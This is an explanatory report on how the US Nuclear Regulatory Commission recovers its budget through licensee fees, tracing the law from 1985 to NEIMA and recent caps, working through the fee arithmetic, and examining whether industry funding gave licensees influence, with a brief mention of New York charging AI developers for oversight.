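# Nuclear Regulatory Commission fee recovery and the industry funding of AI regulators

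## What must nuclear licensees pay, and how has the law changed?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants and users of radioactive materials. It also writes and enforces safety rules and does its own research, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. It regulates 94 power reactors, as well as fuel plants, research reactors and the radioactive sources that hospitals use. Congress created the NRC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and transferred its licensing and regulatory work to the new agency. The President nominates up to five commissioners for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. The fiscal 2026 budget provides for about 2,800 full-time staff.

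Since fiscal 1991, the NRC has recovered most of its budget from the companies and institutions that hold its licences. The law requires it to collect a set share of its budget from those it regulates, an arrangement called fee recovery, and Congress has rewritten the rules several times. Legislators have begun to use industry money for the oversight of advanced AI as well. New York's amended RAISE Act will charge large AI developers for it from 1 January 2027.

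### From appropriation to fee receipt

Each year Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, which is its budget authority. Fees then pay back most of that sum but don't determine it. *Public Law 119–74* (2026) provided $952.7 million for the NRC in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) and $18.8 million for its Inspector General, the internal watchdog, for a total of $971.5 million. In the same act, Congress estimated fee receipts at about $819.4 million, allowed the NRC to keep and use them, and reduced the appropriation by the amount received. Taxpayers cover the remaining $152.1 million or so.

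Fees determine who pays for the NRC's budget, not how much the agency may spend. If licensees paid an extra $10 million one year, the Treasury's contribution would fall by $10 million and the NRC's budget would stay the same. The size of the budget does affect fees. For fiscal 2027, the NRC has requested $892.3 million, a cut of $79.1 million, and it expects fee collections to fall by $62.7 million as a result. Fee funding also gives the agency little freedom to move money within its budget. The NRC must give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before it shifts a program's funding by more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less.

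The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026), a report by Congress's own research staff, also states that fees offset about 85 percent of the NRC's budget. But it says the NRC sends its fee revenue to the Treasury and keeps none, which doesn't fit the appropriations act. Federal agencies must ordinarily hand over their receipts unless a law authorises them to keep the money, and the act gives the NRC that authorisation. The act's wording should take precedence over the report's, though the budget is the same on either account.

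Licensees pay two kinds of fee. Service fees charge an identifiable applicant or licensee, mostly by the hour, for work done on its behalf, such as a licence review or an inspection. Annual fees spread the remaining costs that the law requires the Commission to recover through fees, including most research and rulemaking, across licensees. Most of the later trouble came from charging licensees for work that no identifiable applicant or licensee had requested.

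### From a third of the budget to all of it

Licensees now pay for most of the NRC, but under a 1985 budget law they covered only about 33 percent of its costs. An amendment in 1987 raised that share to 45 percent for fiscal 1988 and 1989, and another in 1989 extended the higher share to fiscal 1990. In a February letter to the Speaker of the House, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) warned that the share would fall back to a third without new legislation. It enclosed a draft bill, in line with the President's budget request, to raise the share to about 100 percent. Under the draft, the annual charge would apply only to power reactors.

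The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA-90), which became law that November, required the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget authority in fiscal 1991 through 1995. It also widened the group that had to pay by allowing the NRC to put an annual charge on any licensee. The only deduction was money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which producers of spent fuel were already paying into. Licensees would have owed $157 million for fiscal 1991 under the earlier law, whereas the new requirement applied to a budget of $465 million. The NRC described cutting that year's federal deficit as a primary purpose of the legislation in *Revision of Fee Schedules; 100% Fee Recovery* (1991), the rule that put the Act into effect.

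The NRC and the reactor owners immediately disagreed about the word "approximately". The owners argued that "approximately 100 percent" left the NRC free to drop costs that no licensee had caused. The NRC replied that the word covered only ordinary error in estimating and collecting fees. The NRC probably had the better reading, because the members of Congress who negotiated the final text had acknowledged that some expenses could not be attributed to any licensee or class of licensees, and they wanted the NRC to recover those expenses from licensees anyway. Under that reading, the NRC could recover them only through the annual fee. Institutions that had never paid before now faced fees too. Of the 448 public comments on the proposed rule, 413 came from people concerned with something other than power reactors.

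### Why Congress cut the share to 90 percent

Congress extended the 100 percent rule in 1993 and amended the fee section again in 1998 and 1999. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999), a short review by the audit office of Congress, shows that the rule was still in force in fiscal 1999, when the NRC had to collect $449.6 million. The NRC had stated its opposition to the rule five years earlier.

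The occasion was the Energy Policy Act of 1992, in which Congress told the NRC to review its annual charges, take public comment, and recommend any change in the law needed to avoid an unfair burden on licensees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994), in the letter that sent the resulting fee policy report to Congress, accepted the licensees' main complaint. They were paying for work that did not benefit them, because those who did benefit paid too little or nothing. The costs at issue were these:

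- certain international activities
- oversight of the Agreement States, which regulate many users of radioactive material in place of the NRC, and general regulatory support for them
- services to other federal agencies, which the law exempted from fees
- the fees that the NRC waived for nonprofit educational institutions
- the discounts it gave to small entities

The Agreement States are the clearest case. At the time there were 29, with about 16,000 materials licensees, and many of the states had adopted the NRC's regulations as their own. The NRC could not charge the states or their licensees an annual fee because none of them held an NRC licence, so about 7,000 NRC licensees, 30 percent of the total, paid for regulatory groundwork that served all 23,000. The NRC estimated the arguably unfair part at about $15 million in fiscal 1993.

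Licensees' second complaint was that fees followed the NRC's costs and bore no relation to the benefit they felt they received. This argument is weaker than the first, because a firm's own sense of what an inspection is worth is a poor guide to what it should cost, and a regulator that set fees that way would struggle to fund itself. The NRC found merit in the complaint only for its materials program, where it stems again from the Agreement State problem.

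The report's main remedy was to remove the listed costs from the fee base. Fees would then recover roughly 90 percent of the budget, and general revenue would supply the other $40–45 million (in fiscal 1993 dollars). The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, also raised concerns about a possible loss of independence, real or perceived. But the change would have shifted costs from licensees to taxpayers while spending caps applied. The President's fiscal 1995 budget omitted it and proposed extending the existing fee law.

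In October 2000, Congress amended OBRA-90 to lower the share recovered through fees by two percentage points a year. The NRC's archived web page *License Fees* lists the steps: 98 percent in fiscal 2001, then 96, 94 and 92, and finally 90 percent in fiscal 2005. The 1990 Act as passed required about 100 percent, though people often mistakenly attribute the 90 percent figure to it.

The amendment ended at the NRC's 1994 figure by lowering a flat percentage, whereas the NRC had asked Congress to name particular activities and remove them from the fee base.

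### What "100 percent" means now

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA) of 2019 went back to naming activities. Its fee provisions repealed and replaced those of OBRA-90 from 1 October 2020, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) explained in its first fee rule under the new law. The sequence since the 1980s looks like this:

| Fiscal years | Share of budget authority to recover | Origin |
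|---|---|---|
| 1987 | about 33 percent | 1985 budget law |
| 1988–1990 | 45 percent | 1987 and 1989 amendments |
| 1991–2000 | about 100 percent, less Nuclear Waste Fund money | OBRA-90, with extensions |
| 2001–2005 | 98, 96, 94, 92, then 90 percent | October 2000 amendment |
| 2006–2020 | 90 percent, less certain exclusions | OBRA-90, as amended |
| 2021 onwards | about 100 percent, less excluded activities | NEIMA |

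The current rule is a subtraction:

*fees to collect ≈ total budget authority − budget authority for excluded activities*

The statute, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, lists what is excluded. Several narrow entries cover money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, work on certain reprocessing wastes, homeland security work other than security inspections and background checks, and the Inspector General's services to a separate nuclear safety board. The list also includes university research, a nuclear science grant program and, until the start of 2031, the cost of building a regulatory framework for advanced reactors.

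One entry, any "fee relief activity, as identified by the Commission", is much looser and has no ceiling on its amount. Most of the 1994 list now falls under it. The NRC therefore has some say in how its costs are divided between licensees and taxpayers, even though Congress fixes the total. In fiscal 2026 it used that discretion for the class of licensees that includes research reactors and medical isotope producers, raising the excluded amount from $1.3 million to $7.5 million. Most of these licensees are exempt from annual fees, so the few that do pay would otherwise have had to cover the costs of the whole class, a smaller version of the Agreement State problem.

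The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) itemises everything that the law took out of fee recovery that year:

| Excluded activity, fiscal 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fee relief identified by the Commission | 76.4 |
| International nuclear export and innovation work | 20.6 |
| Overhead on advanced reactor reviews | 19.4 |
| Regulatory framework for advanced reactors | 19.2 |
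| Generic homeland security | 14.4 |
| Inspector General services for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 1.6 |
| Waste incidental to reprocessing | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **152.6** |

Of the NRC's $971.5 million budget, $152.6 million is excluded from fee recovery. That leaves $818.9 million, which small billing adjustments reduce to $818.8 million, or 84.3 percent of the full budget. Taxpayers therefore still pay nearly one dollar in six under "100 percent" recovery.

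It is also a smaller share than the NRC once collected under the "90 percent" rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015) called for $895.5 million in fees out of appropriations of $1,015.3 million, or about 88 percent. The new rule raised the headline percentage by ten points but barely changed the share of the budget that licensees as a group paid. According to annual figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service, fees came to 85.1 percent of the budget in fiscal 2020, the last year of the old rule, and 85.4 percent in fiscal 2021, the first year of the new one. The likely reason is that a list of exclusions replaced the flat 10 percent that fees had not covered.

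Congress has since lengthened the list. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, added three kinds of exclusion from 1 October 2025:

- international nuclear export and innovation activities
- the overhead that the NRC may no longer include in its hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants, and for developers still preparing an application (the second part lapses in September 2030)
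- early site permit work for demonstrating advanced reactors on Department of Energy sites or at critical national security infrastructure

The early site permit item added nothing to the fiscal 2026 total. The international item seems to be mostly a relabelling, because the NRC was already excluding international work as fee relief. The older fee-relief line for that work fell from $31.4 million to $1.7 million in the same year the new $20.6 million line appeared.

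The overhead exclusion departs from the 1994 argument for excluding costs, which was that the licensees paying them did not benefit from the work. A company whose reactor design the NRC is reviewing does benefit from the review, but Congress chose to charge it less anyway, which subsidizes new entrants. If Congress had granted the discount without the matching exclusion, the NRC would have had to recover the $19.4 million from its other licensees through their annual fees.

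## How does the NRC turn its budget into bills, and who bears the cost?

The NRC has to collect $818.8 million for fiscal 2026, and it expects $188.2 million to come from service fees and $630.6 million from annual fees. NEIMA requires the NRC to charge service fees first, so annual fees go up if service fees fall and the budget doesn't.

### The hourly rate

Under the fiscal 2026 rule, an hour of NRC staff time costs most applicants $337. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets the figure by dividing a large part of its budget by the hours its direct staff work:

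*hourly rate = budgeted cost ÷ (direct staff × productive hours each)*

*$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481) = $788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 ≈ $337*

Direct staff do the core work, such as reviews and inspections, and the NRC counts them in full-time equivalents. The 1,481 hours are the time an average direct employee spends on that work in a year, excluding leave, training and administration. The cost in the numerator covers much more than their pay. It includes supervisors, assistants, travel and "agency support", which means rent, computers, security, the commissioners' offices and the Inspector General. The NRC generally bills separately for contractors who work on a review.

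The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) set that year's hourly rate at $318 by dividing $815.8 million of costs by the hours of 1,703.3 direct staff working 1,507 hours each. The following year, costs fell by 3.3 percent but total hours fell by 8.7 percent, so the rate rose. The NRC lost about 121 direct staff, mainly through voluntary resignations and a federal programme that offered paid leave to employees who agreed to quit. A little of the drop was an accounting change, because the new exclusion for international work removed its staff from the calculation. Hours per person also fell, partly because the pandemic years, when people took less leave, are dropping out of the rolling average.

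Dividing each cost by the hours shows where the extra $19 came from:

| Part of the hourly rate | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of direct staff | $148 | $154 |
| Supervisors, assistants, travel | $47 | $49 |
| Agency support | $122 | $133 |
| **Rate (parts rounded)** | **$318** | **$337** |

Agency support accounts for $11 of the increase, although its total cost fell slightly, from $313.8 million to $312.3 million. One commenter on the proposed rule asked why overhead was nearly flat when the agency had shrunk. The NRC answered that it still has to maintain its buildings, computer systems and security. That is reasonable for a single year, since the resignation of 121 people doesn't lower costs such as leases.

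It is less convincing over a decade or more. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021), a report for the pro-nuclear nonprofit Nuclear Innovation Alliance, gives the average rate between 1995 and 2004 as $214 in 2020 dollars. The rate passed $300 in 2007 as the NRC hired staff for an expected surge in new reactors, most of which were never built. By 2021 staffing was back to its pre-2005 level, but the rate was still around $280.

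### Dividing the remainder among reactors

For power reactors, the annual fee starts from the $682.4 million that the NRC budgets for regulating them as a class. It subtracts $158.6 million of expected service fees and adds a net $3.8 million, mostly for shared transport and low-level waste work. That leaves $527.6 million:

*$527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors ≈ $5.554 million each*

Each reactor also pays $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel storage and decommissioning, bringing its total to $5.879 million. A small old reactor pays the same as a large new one. The NRC has a separate fee scale for small modular reactors that varies with their power, but none is operating yet.

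The annual fee per reactor was $5.319 million in fiscal 2025. It rose partly because the reactor class's budget grew by $13.5 million, some of it for an office relocation, and partly because expected service fees fell by $15.5 million. Service fees fell partly because the NRC had finished a large design review, a government shutdown interrupted billing, and faster licence renewals took fewer billable hours. Owners seeking renewals saved money, but the budget didn't shrink to match, so the NRC recovered the difference through a higher annual fee for every reactor.

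The same arithmetic applies when a reactor closes. Suppose the $527.6 million stays fixed:

| Reactors paying | Annual fee each | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | $5.55 million | – |
| 94 | $5.61 million | 1.1 percent |
| 85 | $6.21 million | 12 percent |
| 80 | $6.60 million | 19 percent |

In general, losing *k* reactors out of *N* raises the fee per reactor by a fraction *k ÷ (N − k)*, so each closure adds slightly more to the remaining reactors' fees than the one before. The 94-reactor row is close to what would have happened if Palisades, a Michigan plant that had shut down, had not rejoined the operating class in time for the fiscal 2026 fee. With the same total to collect, the fee for each of the other 94 reactors would have been about $59,000 higher.

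Holding the total fixed somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the NRC has less work to do when a reactor closes. But the NRC bills most inspections and licence reviews as service fees, which the $527.6 million excludes. Much of that sum pays for research, rulemaking and overhead, and the NRC would still need most of this with 85 reactors.

Reactor closures in the 2010s left fewer plants to share the NRC's fees. At a 2021 panel covered in World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel*, Caroline Cochran, co-founder of the reactor developer Oklo, objected to each closure adding to the burden on the remaining plants. Over the longer run, though, fees did not spiral, because the NRC cut its spending. In 2014 it launched Project Aim, a programme to shrink the agency to fit a smaller workload. According to Gilbert and colleagues, staff numbers fell by a quarter between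 2015 and 2020, from about 3,900 to under 3,000, and the budget fell by almost 30 percent between 2010 and 2020 after inflation. The NRC also merged its offices for new and operating reactors, partly because hourly fees from new applicants were dwindling.

NEIMA caps the annual reactor fee at the fiscal 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which comes to $6.537 million for fiscal 2026. The actual fee is 15 percent below that cap, even though several reactors closed between those years. When payers leave, either the remaining ones pay more or the regulator gets smaller, and over this period the NRC got smaller.

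A few companies pay most of the money. Power reactors supply $686.2 million in annual and service fees, or 84 percent of everything the NRC collects. Constellation Energy, the largest operator, runs 21 of the 95 reactors, so it pays about 22 percent of the class's annual fees. That is $117 million, or 14 percent of all NRC fees. If Constellation's fleet closed and the class's total annual fees stayed the same, each of the other 74 reactors would owe 28 percent more in annual fees. About 2,200 hospitals, industrial radiographers and other users of radioactive material together pay $47.3 million in annual fees.

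### The first applicant's bill

New applicants pay no annual fee until they have something to operate, so their complaint is about the hourly fees. The best-documented case is NuScale, whose small modular reactor was the first advanced design to go through NRC design certification. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that NuScale's NRC fees were $70 million, equal to at least 14 years of annual fees for an operating reactor at the rates of the time. The formal review took about three and a half years, and the whole process, including early talks with the NRC, took more than ten. NuScale put its total cost at over half a billion dollars, so the fees were at most 14 percent of the total. The rest went on development and engineering, including some work to answer the NRC's questions.

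The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that the first company to apply with a new type of reactor pays for work that later applicants also use. The NRC wrote its rules for large light-water reactors, the conventional kind cooled by ordinary water. When a company applies with a different design, it and the NRC staff have to work out which rules apply, and the company pays for the staff's time at the hourly rate. The next applicant gets the answers, and the trained staff, for much less. The NRC also struggles to train staff in advance, because until an application arrives it can bill only existing licensees, who may not want to pay for the training.

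The fees are harder for small companies to bear because they must pay them years before earning any revenue. The bill is also open-ended, since the NRC's cost estimate was not binding. Kairos Power, which is developing a salt-cooled reactor, had spent about $2 million on NRC fees before its formal review began, according to World Nuclear News. Oklo paid $1 million in a single year.

One argument for charging applicants is that they cause the work and receive the licence. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1979, when it held that the NRC could charge an identifiable beneficiary without deducting the public's share of the benefit. Peter Hastings of Kairos, who wanted relief from the fees, also warned that free reviews would need some protection against frivolous applications.

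This reply is a good answer to the broadest form of the complaint, that the public should pay for licensing because nuclear power is good for the climate. The climate benefit may justify subsidising reactors, but the subsidy needn't come through the regulator's fees. The reply is a much weaker answer to the point about learning. An applicant who pays the NRC to work out how its rules fit a new technology is paying for groundwork that its competitors will also use, which is the Agreement State problem again. It is hard to say how much of NuScale's $70 million went to such groundwork.

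### Does slow work pay?

Billing more hours doesn't raise the NRC's budget, and the extra fees go elsewhere. Critics sometimes assume that the NRC, like a law firm, makes more money when it bills more hours, which would give it an incentive to take longer.

If a reactor review overruns by 10,000 hours, the applicant owes another $3.37 million at $337 an hour. If the NRC expected the overrun when it set that year's fees, the extra income lowers annual fees by about $35,000 per reactor. Otherwise, it benefits the Treasury. The NRC itself doesn't gain from a slow review, though operators of existing reactors might gain a little when a competitor's review is slow.

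The NRC could benefit indirectly from having more work, since a busy agency has a better case for a bigger budget the next year. That seems like a weak motive, because Congress gave the NRC between $32 million and $69 million less than the President requested in each of the five years before Gilbert and colleagues' report, according to their count.

The more serious problem is that the NRC loses no money by working slowly. The applicant pays for every wasted hour, and until recently nothing in the fee system discouraged this. The faster licence renewals show that the NRC can improve under hourly billing, but managers or Congress have to push for it.

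### Discounts, ceilings and caps

Congress's main answer for new designs is a lower price per hour. Since October 2025, applicants for advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate, which counts only the pay and benefits of direct staff in the reactor safety programme:

*$282.8 million ÷ 1,831,405 hours ≈ $154*

The discount takes 54 percent off the full hourly rate, and taxpayers cover the overhead it leaves out. The first applicant pays less for each hour of learning, but still pays for the same number of hours. The discount ends with the first licence, and later amendments and renewals are charged at the full rate.

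NEIMA's limits protect existing licensees less than they appear to. At the fiscal 2026 total, 15 reactors would have to close before the reactor fee exceeded its ceiling. NEIMA also limits corporate support, which makes up nearly all of agency support, to 28 percent of the NRC's budget request from fiscal 2025 onwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* put it at about $309 million out of $971.5 million, or 32 percent. Both limits apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", which is presumably why the NRC can exceed the second.

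The newest remedy limits the size of the whole bill. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for fixed deadlines for NRC decisions and fixed caps on service fees to enforce them. The caps took effect on 1 October 2026, and the NRC has left the deadlines to a later rule. Each cap is a number of staff hours times the hourly rate, plus an allowance for contractors:

| Review | Staff hours | Contractors | Cap at $337 | Cap at $154 |
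|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification, no prior approvals | 90,700 | $3.0 million | $33.6 million | $17.0 million |
| Licence to build and operate, no prior approvals | 85,000 | $1.5 million | $30.1 million | $14.6 million |
| Construction permit | 45,500 | $3.0 million | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Reactor licence renewal | 14,000 | $0.7 million | $5.4 million | – |

The NRC based the hours on past reviews, after removing outliers and allowing for expected efficiencies. It will set a lower, tailored cap for an application that looks simpler than the worst case, which matters for very small reactors because the table groups them with large ones. It will also update the table each year for changes in the hourly rate, so if more staff leave and the rate rises again, caps for future applicants will rise too.

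A design like NuScale's would now face a cap of $17.0 million, about a quarter of its estimated $70 million. That comparison overstates the saving, because the cap covers only fees incurred after the NRC accepts a complete application. Some commenters wanted coverage to start on submission, but the NRC refused, saying it can't judge the work involved until it has a complete application. The early talks that cost Kairos $2 million would still fall outside the cap.

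The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure". This means something within a diligent applicant's control, not caused by the NRC, that leads to substantial delay or significant extra work. A request to pause the review could count, but a government shutdown on its own would not.

Commenters asked the NRC who pays when a review runs over and the applicant isn't at fault, and in particular whether the excess would be added to annual fees. The NRC replied that neither applicants nor licensees would pay the excess through either kind of fee, and that it would continue the review. It cited its authority under NEIMA to exclude activities from fee recovery. It didn't say who would pay, but if fees don't cover the excess, the money can only come from the Treasury, and so from taxpayers.

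Some commenters also feared that staff would avoid work likely to exceed a cap, or that applicants would delay once further hours were free. The NRC disagreed and expects the caps to make its teams more efficient. The applicant failure rule partly addresses the concern about applicants, provided the NRC is willing to enforce it. The concern about staff is harder to dismiss. An overrun wouldn't reduce the NRC's budget, but it would use up staff time meant for other reviews, and managers would have to explain why they had exceeded a published cap.

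## Does paying for the regulator give licensees power over it?

Licensees pay about 84 percent of the NRC's budget, and one company pays 14 percent of all NRC fees. Payments this large could give licensees influence in three ways. A licensee could withhold its fees or threaten to. It could lobby Congress to shrink the budget that its fees support. Or the NRC could treat licensees leniently for fear of losing them.

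Licensees gain almost no power over the NRC by withholding fees. The fees are compulsory, and the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that doesn't pay. A boycott wouldn't shrink the NRC's budget either, since Congress sets it.

The NRC also has little reason to go easy on companies to keep them as payers. A reactor operator can't switch to another federal regulator. It can close the reactor, but the NRC loses no funding that year. Closures helped to shrink the agency over the 2010s, so its staff have some stake in the industry's health, but so would the staff of a nuclear regulator funded entirely by taxpayers.

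Licensees can still lobby Congress, and fee recovery arguably gives them more reason to, since a company that persuades Congress to cut the NRC's budget gets lower fees as well as lighter oversight.

### The 1998 budget threat

Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico with strong ties to the nuclear industry, chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the NRC. In June 1998 he threatened to slash the agency's budget, as Zeller (2011) recounted in *Nuclear Agency Is Criticized as Too Close to Its Industry*. The day before the full committee took up the proposal, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned in a public statement that the proposal would eliminate more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff (*Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1998). Over 500 of them oversaw power plants, and they made up nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for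 reactor safety.

The subcommittee's draft report compared the NRC's spending on reactor oversight with that of the French and Japanese programmes combined. Jackson reasonably replied that France had one national utility, three standard reactor designs and no resident inspectors, whereas the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs. The foreign figures also left out safety research. She added that the nuclear industry had long made several of the report's complaints.

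Congress settled on a much smaller cut. The President had requested $488.6 million for fiscal 1999. The Senate passed a bill with $470.8 million, 3.6 percent less than the request, and the House passed one with $467.5 million, 4.3 percent less. Zeller wrote that the budget "was not ultimately cut", which is true of the deep cuts that had been threatened, but the NRC still had to plan for less than it had requested. The NRC (1998) told Domenici in a letter that July that it expected to lose about 170 posts by the end of fiscal 2000 under the Senate bill.

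In the same letter, Jackson told Domenici that the NRC was cutting back reactor inspection and oversight, curtailing some safety research and ending its studies of operating experience with nuclear materials. She presented these steps as a response to Congress's concerns and did not ask for most of the money back, though she admitted some uncertainty about how the cuts would affect regulation.

Licensees couldn't refuse to pay the NRC, but their lobby could ask Congress to make the agency's income conditional on reform. Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby, urged Congress to authorise the NRC's budget one year at a time, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. He also wanted the agency's power to collect fees to need renewal every year until it had finished its reforms.

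The reforms came quickly. In July 1999 the NRC (1999) told Congress that it was rewriting its strategic plan to reflect them. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the agency, later credited it with changes to enforcement, a licence renewal programme and a more risk-based approach since his first hearing in July 1998 (U.S. Senate hearing record). In 2000 the NRC began a new oversight system, under which it issues fewer violations and grades them by colour. The House committee had also wanted licence renewals to take no more than two years, when the NRC was planning on three, and by 2007 the average review took two. As of 2011 the NRC had not turned down any renewal application since it granted the first in 2000.

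People who watched this happen disagree about the cause. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and longtime critic of the NRC, blames the threat of cuts. In *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), a page by the campaign group San Onofre Safety, he dates the end of aggressive regulation to 4 June 1998, the day the committee met. He says the threat was to cut the budget by 40 percent, but that figure was the share of reactor safety staff at risk. The proposal covered about 24 percent of all staff. According to Zeller, Jackson told her employees in a speech that the industry had sent a clear message. In a more diplomatic letter to Domenici, she called the two spending bills "a catalyst" for a revised approach and said the NRC already had a number of improvements underway.

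Her letter is probably close to the truth. The NRC had made licence renewal easier in 1995, three years before the threat, when it stopped requiring operators to prove that they were complying with their current licences. Colvin also argued that reform should be faster because electricity markets were opening to competition. The threat therefore seems to have sped up changes that had already begun, and may have made them go further.

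The changes did not necessarily make plants less safe. By 2011 emergency shutdowns had become less common, and workers' radiation exposure and safety system failures were at their lowest in more than a decade. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but good averages are weak evidence about the risk of a rare, severe accident.

Fee recovery played a limited part in the episode. Under the 100 percent rule then in force, a budget cut mainly benefited licensees, so saving taxpayers' money was a poor reason for one. But licensees saved little. Leaving out the Nuclear Waste Fund, the Senate bill cut $16.3 million from the request, or at most $157,000 for each of the 104 reactors. Had the budget fallen by 24 percent along with the staff, each reactor might have saved about $1.1 million a year. By comparison, a single plant's licence renewal could put billions of dollars of revenue and investment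 at stake. Operators would have had good reason to lobby for more lenient regulation even if taxpayers had funded the whole NRC budget.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The best-known accusation that the NRC put an operator's finances ahead of safety concerns Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of many reactors. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor could lose cooling water. The agency asked 12 plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant an expensive shutdown for any plant that hadn't already scheduled one.

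Most of the plants complied. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in late March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down and sent it to the Commission in November. They then compromised with the company, letting it run the reactor until 16 February 2002, about six and a half weeks past the deadline, with some extra precautions.

In early March workers found that acid leaking from the cooling water had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid. GAO (2004) described the cavity as "pineapple-sized" and the problem as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The reactor stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy paid more than $33.5 million in penalties, and prosecutors won convictions against two of its engineers for lying to investigators.

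The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, quoted all five of Bell's findings to rebut them. The first was that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". Bell also found that staff had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, and that they had agreed to the delay without fully understanding the company's precautions or documenting their analysis.

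Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, replied for a unanimous Commission. He accepted part of the criticism about documentation and rejected almost everything else as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". His main arguments were these:

- The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern that would rule out running until 16 February.
- The NRC's original request had invited plants to justify a later inspection, and FirstEnergy had done so.
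- The cracks that workers eventually found were within the range that the staff had predicted.
- The staff didn't know about the corrosion, so it was unfair to judge their decision by it.

The third argument is the strongest, at least on the cracks. The reply is less convincing on the owner's costs. Meserve argued that the NRC considers such costs only after it has satisfied itself on safety, and the staff may well have followed that order. But waiting apparently benefited only FirstEnergy, so its costs must have counted for something once the staff judged the risk acceptable. Bell also reported that the head of the reactor office had said the NRC couldn't assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections, which is hard to reconcile with a relaxed view of their date.

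Critics outside the agency went further than Bell. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* describes the compromise as reversing a conclusion that staff had reached after much more deliberation. The NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, blamed a management culture that put the financial concerns of FirstEnergy's executives first. George Mulley, who investigated the case for the Inspector General, thought NRC officials feared the company would fight them in court.

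Bell's findings and Meserve's reply both discuss FirstEnergy's costs at length, but neither mentions the fees it paid the NRC. The agency also had no money at stake, because a reactor owes its annual fee whether or not it is running. If staff deferred to FirstEnergy, fear of lawsuits is a better explanation than fear of losing its fees.

The budget threat of 1998 may have indirectly influenced the NRC's decision at Davis-Besse. Bell traced the weight given to FirstEnergy's costs to the NRC's performance goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden on licensees. The NRC was developing performance goals in 1999, while it was rewriting its strategic plan to reflect the reforms Congress wanted. Pressure over the budget may therefore have changed the goals the agency set for its staff, who then acted on them at Davis-Besse. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the goal came from the threat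 or that staff would have refused the delay without it.

### Evidence from banks and drug makers

No tax-funded agency does the same job as the NRC, so any comparison has to come from another industry. The OECD reports that half of all regulators in its data are funded entirely by fees, and it doesn't consider any funding source right or wrong in every case.

Banking offers the best natural experiment on why some regulators are more lenient than others. Since the 1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many American banks on a fixed 12- or 18-month rotation. The same bank therefore faces two regulators applying the same rules, and it can't choose which one comes next. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared their safety ratings. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors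 partly undid this by upgrading more often.

The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks failed to repay government aid after the financial crisis. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they cared about the local economy. They were also more lenient where they lacked money and skilled staff. The "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them, did not explain the difference.

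This comparison can't isolate the effect of fees, since state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways. But the finding about resources is directly relevant to the NRC. A regulator without enough staff can become lenient even if nobody there wants to please the industry, so a successful campaign to cut its budget is more dangerous than a payer's threats. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of research on bank supervisors, also suggests that resources matter. It concludes that more intensive supervision makes banks less risky. It finds mixed evidence on whether supervisors' personal incentives affect their decisions, and the more recent studies it covers suggest that capture may not play a large role in the United States or Europe.

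Unlike reactor operators, banks can change regulators by changing their charter. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back. A regulator that depends on assessments therefore has reason to fear losing a large payer.

Washington Mutual is the usual cautionary example. The $300 billion savings bank collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. Its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by assessments on the savings banks it oversaw. Congressional investigators largely blamed the failure on slow corrective action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by that office and the federal deposit insurer. The office had a financial motive for leniency, but that doesn't show that fees caused the delay. The NRC doesn't have this motive, because Constellation can't move its reactors to a rival agency.

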